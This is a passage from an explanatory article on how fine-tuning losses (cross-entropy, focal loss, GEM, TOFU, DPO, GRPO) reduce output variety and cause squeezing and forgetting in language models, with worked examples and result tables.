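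On short instructions, overlap rose in all six models, from an average of 16 to 44. On story writing, it rose in five models and fell in Qwen-3-8B, from 24.9 to 22.3. The average over all six went from 14 to 23. Qwen-3-8B's developers had already trained it beyond pretraining, and it produced step-by-step reasoning even when the task was a story. Quality rose in every model on both tasks.

Klypa and Cherednichenko propose two causes. The model may neglect patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data, and it may forget alternatives learned in pretraining. The second cause is fine-tuning's downward push on the probability of answers the data does not show. The first needs a further explanation, because a model that minimises cross-entropy would give a rare pattern a probability equal to its frequency in the data. Overfitting to the common patterns could cause this neglect, as could Adam's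 tendency to underestimate the probability of rare tokens.

SFT doesn't always make a model's predictions more concentrated. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on 46,000 problems with solutions written by another model. Entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens, was 0.15 before fine-tuning and 0.31 afterwards, although it fell during fine-tuning. A model whose predictions start out very concentrated can evidently gain variety from new data.

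### Losses that weaken the push

Klypa and Cherednichenko tested several replacements for cross-entropy. Focal loss, which comes from image recognition, multiplies every logit gradient by

g = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

where p is the probability of the demonstrated token and γ sets the strength. With γ = 2, g is about 1.2 when p is 10% and 0.03 when p is 90%. Training therefore concentrates on tokens that the model predicts badly, and the push on all other tokens almost stops once the demonstrated one is likely.

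GEM, the method of Li and colleagues, changes how the push is divided. Where cross-entropy uses the probability p_j of an undemonstrated token j, GEM uses

q_j = p_j^(1/β) / Σ_i p_i^(1/β)

where β lies between 0 and 1. This makes small probabilities smaller still, so unlikely tokens get a weaker push. Klypa and Cherednichenko's own method, tempered focal loss (TOFU), multiplies GEM's gradient by g.

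For example, suppose the demonstrated token has reached 90%, another token has 9% and a third has 1%. With β = 0.7 and γ = 2, the downward pushes are:

| Loss | Push on the 9% token | Push on the 1% token |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Focal | 0.0026 | 0.0003 |
| GEM | 0.036 | 0.0016 |
| TOFU | 0.0010 | 0.00005 |

These pushes never reach zero, so the altered losses slow the decline but don't stop it. In the breakfast example, ten steps of GEM leave each of the other drinks with a probability of 5.2% instead of 2.6%. GEM stops pushing other tokens down only in the limiting case β = 0, where it lowers only the model's top choice until the demonstrated token replaces it.

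Averaged over the six models, the results were:

| Training loss | Short instructions: overlap | Short instructions: quality | Stories: overlap | Stories: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.1 | 3.6 | 13.9 | 3.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 43.6 | 4.1 | 23.4 | 4.6 |
| Focal | 27.8 | 4.0 | 15.7 | 4.5 |
| GEM | 25.9 | 4.0 | 13.2 | 4.4 |
| TOFU | 20.9 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| λ-PR | 3.3 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 |

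λ-PR ignores tokens that the model already predicts well, among other changes. It produced the most varied text, but the quality was too low to be useful. With the other three losses, variety increased a great deal and quality fell only slightly. A test that counts answers with different meanings ranked the losses in much the same order, so the gain wasn't only in wording.

Klypa and Cherednichenko take the success of focal loss as evidence that models lose variety by neglecting rare patterns, and the success of GEM as evidence that they lose it by forgetting. The comparison can't fully separate these causes, because focal loss also weakens the downward push on tokens the data does not show. Scores on two multiple-choice knowledge tests were about the same after training with cross-entropy, focal loss, GEM and TOFU. The models trained with cross-entropy had lost variety, but these tests did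 not detect noticeably less factual knowledge in them than in the others.

Li and colleagues did find less forgetting with GEM. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about the same kind of data, its average score on six general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 with cross-entropy. GEM also kept the weights closer to their pretrained values, so smaller changes throughout the network may have reduced the forgetting. In a programming test, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts was correct rose from 75.5% to 82.5%, while the success rate of single attempts stayed at about 33%.

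Variety is more useful at some positions in a text than at others. After "the area is 5 × 3 =", only one number is right, but a solution can often begin in several ways. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) therefore adds a term only where the model is undecided. In the paper's best setting, these are the 30% of positions where the model's two most likely tokens have the lowest combined probability. The term is (p − ½)², where p is again the probability of the demonstrated token.

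The complete loss still pushes p towards 100%, although Chen and colleagues describe the term as pulling p towards 50%. Adding the term to cross-entropy multiplies every logit gradient by (1 − p)(1 + 2p), which is 1 at p = 50% and 0.28 at p = 90%. The combined loss therefore works much like focal loss at selected positions.

They tested it on mathematics with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. After SFT, average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 22.0% with their method and 22.3% with cross-entropy. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, it was 37.7% with their method and 35.7% with cross-entropy. Without selecting positions, their method reached 35.1%. The gain also depends on the share of positions selected, since applying the term to 50% or 20% of them gave almost no improvement over cross-entropy.

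Results for GEM on mathematics are mixed. Chen and colleagues found that it did worse than cross-entropy after both stages. Wang and colleagues found that it did better after SFT, scoring 49.3% against 48.5%, and that it also did better on tests of general knowledge. The two studies used different models and training data.

### The squeezing effect

SFT lowers the probability of answers missing from the data only as a side effect of raising the probability of the demonstrated one. Some later training methods lower the probability of particular answers on purpose. Ren and Sutherland found that this can also suppress many other answers, which they call the squeezing effect.

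Training the model to lower the probability of answer k reverses the usual gradient. The logit of k falls by η(1 − p_k), and the logit of every other answer j rises by ηp_j, so the most likely of the other answers gets the largest rise. After the softmax, less likely answers can lose probability even though their logits rose.

Take four answers with probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%. One step with η = 1 gives:

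| Answer | Before | After lowering D | After lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Lowering the probability of D frees less than one percentage point, but A gains nine, nearly all of them from B and C. Lowering the probability of A spreads it over the other answers. Training therefore does the most damage when it lowers the probability of an answer that is already unlikely.

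When training deliberately lowers an answer's probability, the downward push approaches full strength as the answer becomes unlikely, whereas the push from ordinary fine-tuning fades. The probability removed goes to the answer the model already considered most likely, whether or not it is a good one, instead of to a demonstrated answer.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method that can cause squeezing. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and increases the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's. This ratio can grow while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. DPO weakens its updates as the ratio grows. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, argues that this is often not enough for "easy negatives", rejected answers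 that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. It attributes squeezing to the unregulated gradient from these answers.

Ren and Sutherland observed the effect during DPO. The chosen answers, the rejected answers and rephrasings of both became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen answer. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs.

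Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the same pattern in Pythia-410M. They also tested a gate that weakens the push on a rejected answer once its probability is low. The table shows changes in log-probability relative to the model before DPO, except for the first column, which shows how far the gap between chosen and rejected answers widened:

| Method | Gap | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
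|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after SFT on both answers | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO with gate | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Plain DPO made the chosen answers less likely and the unrelated ones far less likely. This is visible only in the columns other than the gap, which is the usual measure and the one on which plain DPO scores best.

Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, which makes the rejected answers less unlikely when DPO starts. In their experiments this reduced squeezing, and after four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers in 69% of comparisons. In Mouiche and Bahi's test, it protected unrelated answers somewhat but did not stop the chosen answers from becoming less likely.

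Reinforcement learning can also lower the probability of unlikely answers. In GRPO, one such method, the model generates several solutions to a problem, and training raises the probability of the correct ones and lowers that of the wrong ones. Ren extends the analysis of squeezing to GRPO and identifies tokens in wrong answers that training should not penalise, because a wrong solution often contains steps that a correct one needs.

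Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and repeatedly measured the share of competition problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts. This share did not rise steadily with more training. They attribute this to squeezing, though a plateau could also mean that the remaining problems were too hard for the model.

Their remedy alternates GRPO with training the model to imitate a sample of its own solutions, favouring unlikely ones. With a smaller model, it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts on one benchmark from 53.3% to 63.3%. If that benchmark has 30 problems, as seems likely from these percentages, the gain is three problems.

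### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

Despite squeezing, reinforcement learning often preserves old abilities better than SFT. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies with this result. One explanation it cites is that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution to the new task that stays close to the original model's probabilities. In another study it cites, models also forgot less after SFT when the training answers resembled their own.

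Liang and colleagues ask whether SFT can cause forgetting even when every demonstrated answer is correct. They analyse a softmax classifier with fixed features, whose outputs express one of two meanings, such as yes or no. Each meaning can be expressed by several outputs in different styles. All tasks share the same rule for which meaning is right, but each task has its own kind of prompt and a teacher that prefers certain styles.

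SFT raises the exact output that the teacher used. Reinforcement learning in this model rewards any output with the right meaning, and changes the logit of output a in proportion to

p_a (R_a − R̄)

where R_a is 1 for a right meaning and 0 for a wrong one, and R̄ is the average reward. Outputs with the same meaning and the same probability get the same change. If the model starts with no preference between styles, reinforcement learning therefore never creates one.

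Learning to prefer one wording over another can change the meaning of the model's answer, because the model gives the output with the highest logit. Suppose the right answer to an old question is yes, and the logits are 3 for both "yes" and "yep" and 2 for both "no" and "nope". Training on other questions then teaches the model to prefer "nope" to "no", which raises the logit of "nope" on the old question to 3.5 and lowers that of "no" to 0.5. The average of these two logits is still 2, but the model now answers "nope" because its logit is the highest.

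Liang and colleagues prove that this can happen to a model that starts with no errors. The average feature vector of the new prompts must be nonzero, and the teacher's preference must be stronger for one meaning than for the other. SFT then causes errors on both the old and new tasks, while reinforcement learning causes none. The proof uses exact averages over all prompts, and the errors disappear if SFT continues long enough with small steps.

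In simulations with eight tasks in sequence and 25 prompts per task, reinforcement learning also made some errors, but fewer than SFT at every learning rate. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed either the teachers' preferences or the off-centre prompts and used near-exact averages. This supports their mechanism within the model, but doesn't show how much of the forgetting in real language models comes from style.

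Real models also start out more likely to give some right answers than others, and by the same formula, reinforcement learning widens the gap. If "yes" has a probability of 60% and "yep" 20%, and both are right, the logit of "yes" rises three times as much. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce variety even when it protects old abilities. It narrows a model towards the rewarded answers that were already most likely, whereas SFT narrows it towards its teacher's answers.

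### When narrowing is the aim

Engineers fine-tune a model partly to rule out most of its possible outputs. Some of a pretrained model's varied replies ignore the question, and losing those is an improvement. This is probably one reason quality rose as variety fell in Klypa and Cherednichenko's tests. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding high entropy at every token lowered average accuracy on three knowledge tests from 51.3% to 50.4%, while rewarding it only at the 20% most uncertain tokens raised accuracy to 52.3%.

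Overlap and entropy can't distinguish good narrowing from bad, because they change in the same way whether a model drops nonsense or valid answers. It is better to measure the total probability of the valid answers separately from how evenly the model divides it among them. Suppose the four breakfast drinks start with 15% each, and the other 40% goes to replies that ignore the question. After fine-tuning, "tea" has 92% and the other drinks have 2% each. The total for valid answers has risen from 60% to 98%, which is what the engineer wanted, but the effective number of drinks (the exponential of the entropy among them) has fallen from 4 to about 1.3.

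Nobody can list all the valid answers to an open-ended prompt, but a tester can collect several good answers per prompt, keep them out of training, and track their probabilities alongside those of bad answers. Ren and Sutherland's rephrasings and shuffled sentences are a simple version of this test. A fall in probability is harmless for the shuffled sentences but may be a real loss for the rephrasings.

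In mathematics, a program can check the answers, so testers can compare a model's average success rate with its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in several attempts. On one benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had 15.1% average success and 30.9% coverage after cross-entropy training. Training with TOFU instead gave slightly lower average success, 14.7%, but raised coverage to 38.6%, because the model could find solutions that the cross-entropy model missed.

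Whether this narrowing matters depends on whether the model will be trained further. Chen and colleagues also tested DFT, a loss function that reweights tokens by the model's confidence in them. Among the methods whose overlap they measured on Llama, DFT produced the narrowest model, with the highest overlap. It also had the best accuracy after SFT, 25.4%, but the worst after reinforcement learning, 31.0%, compared with 35.7% for cross-entropy.
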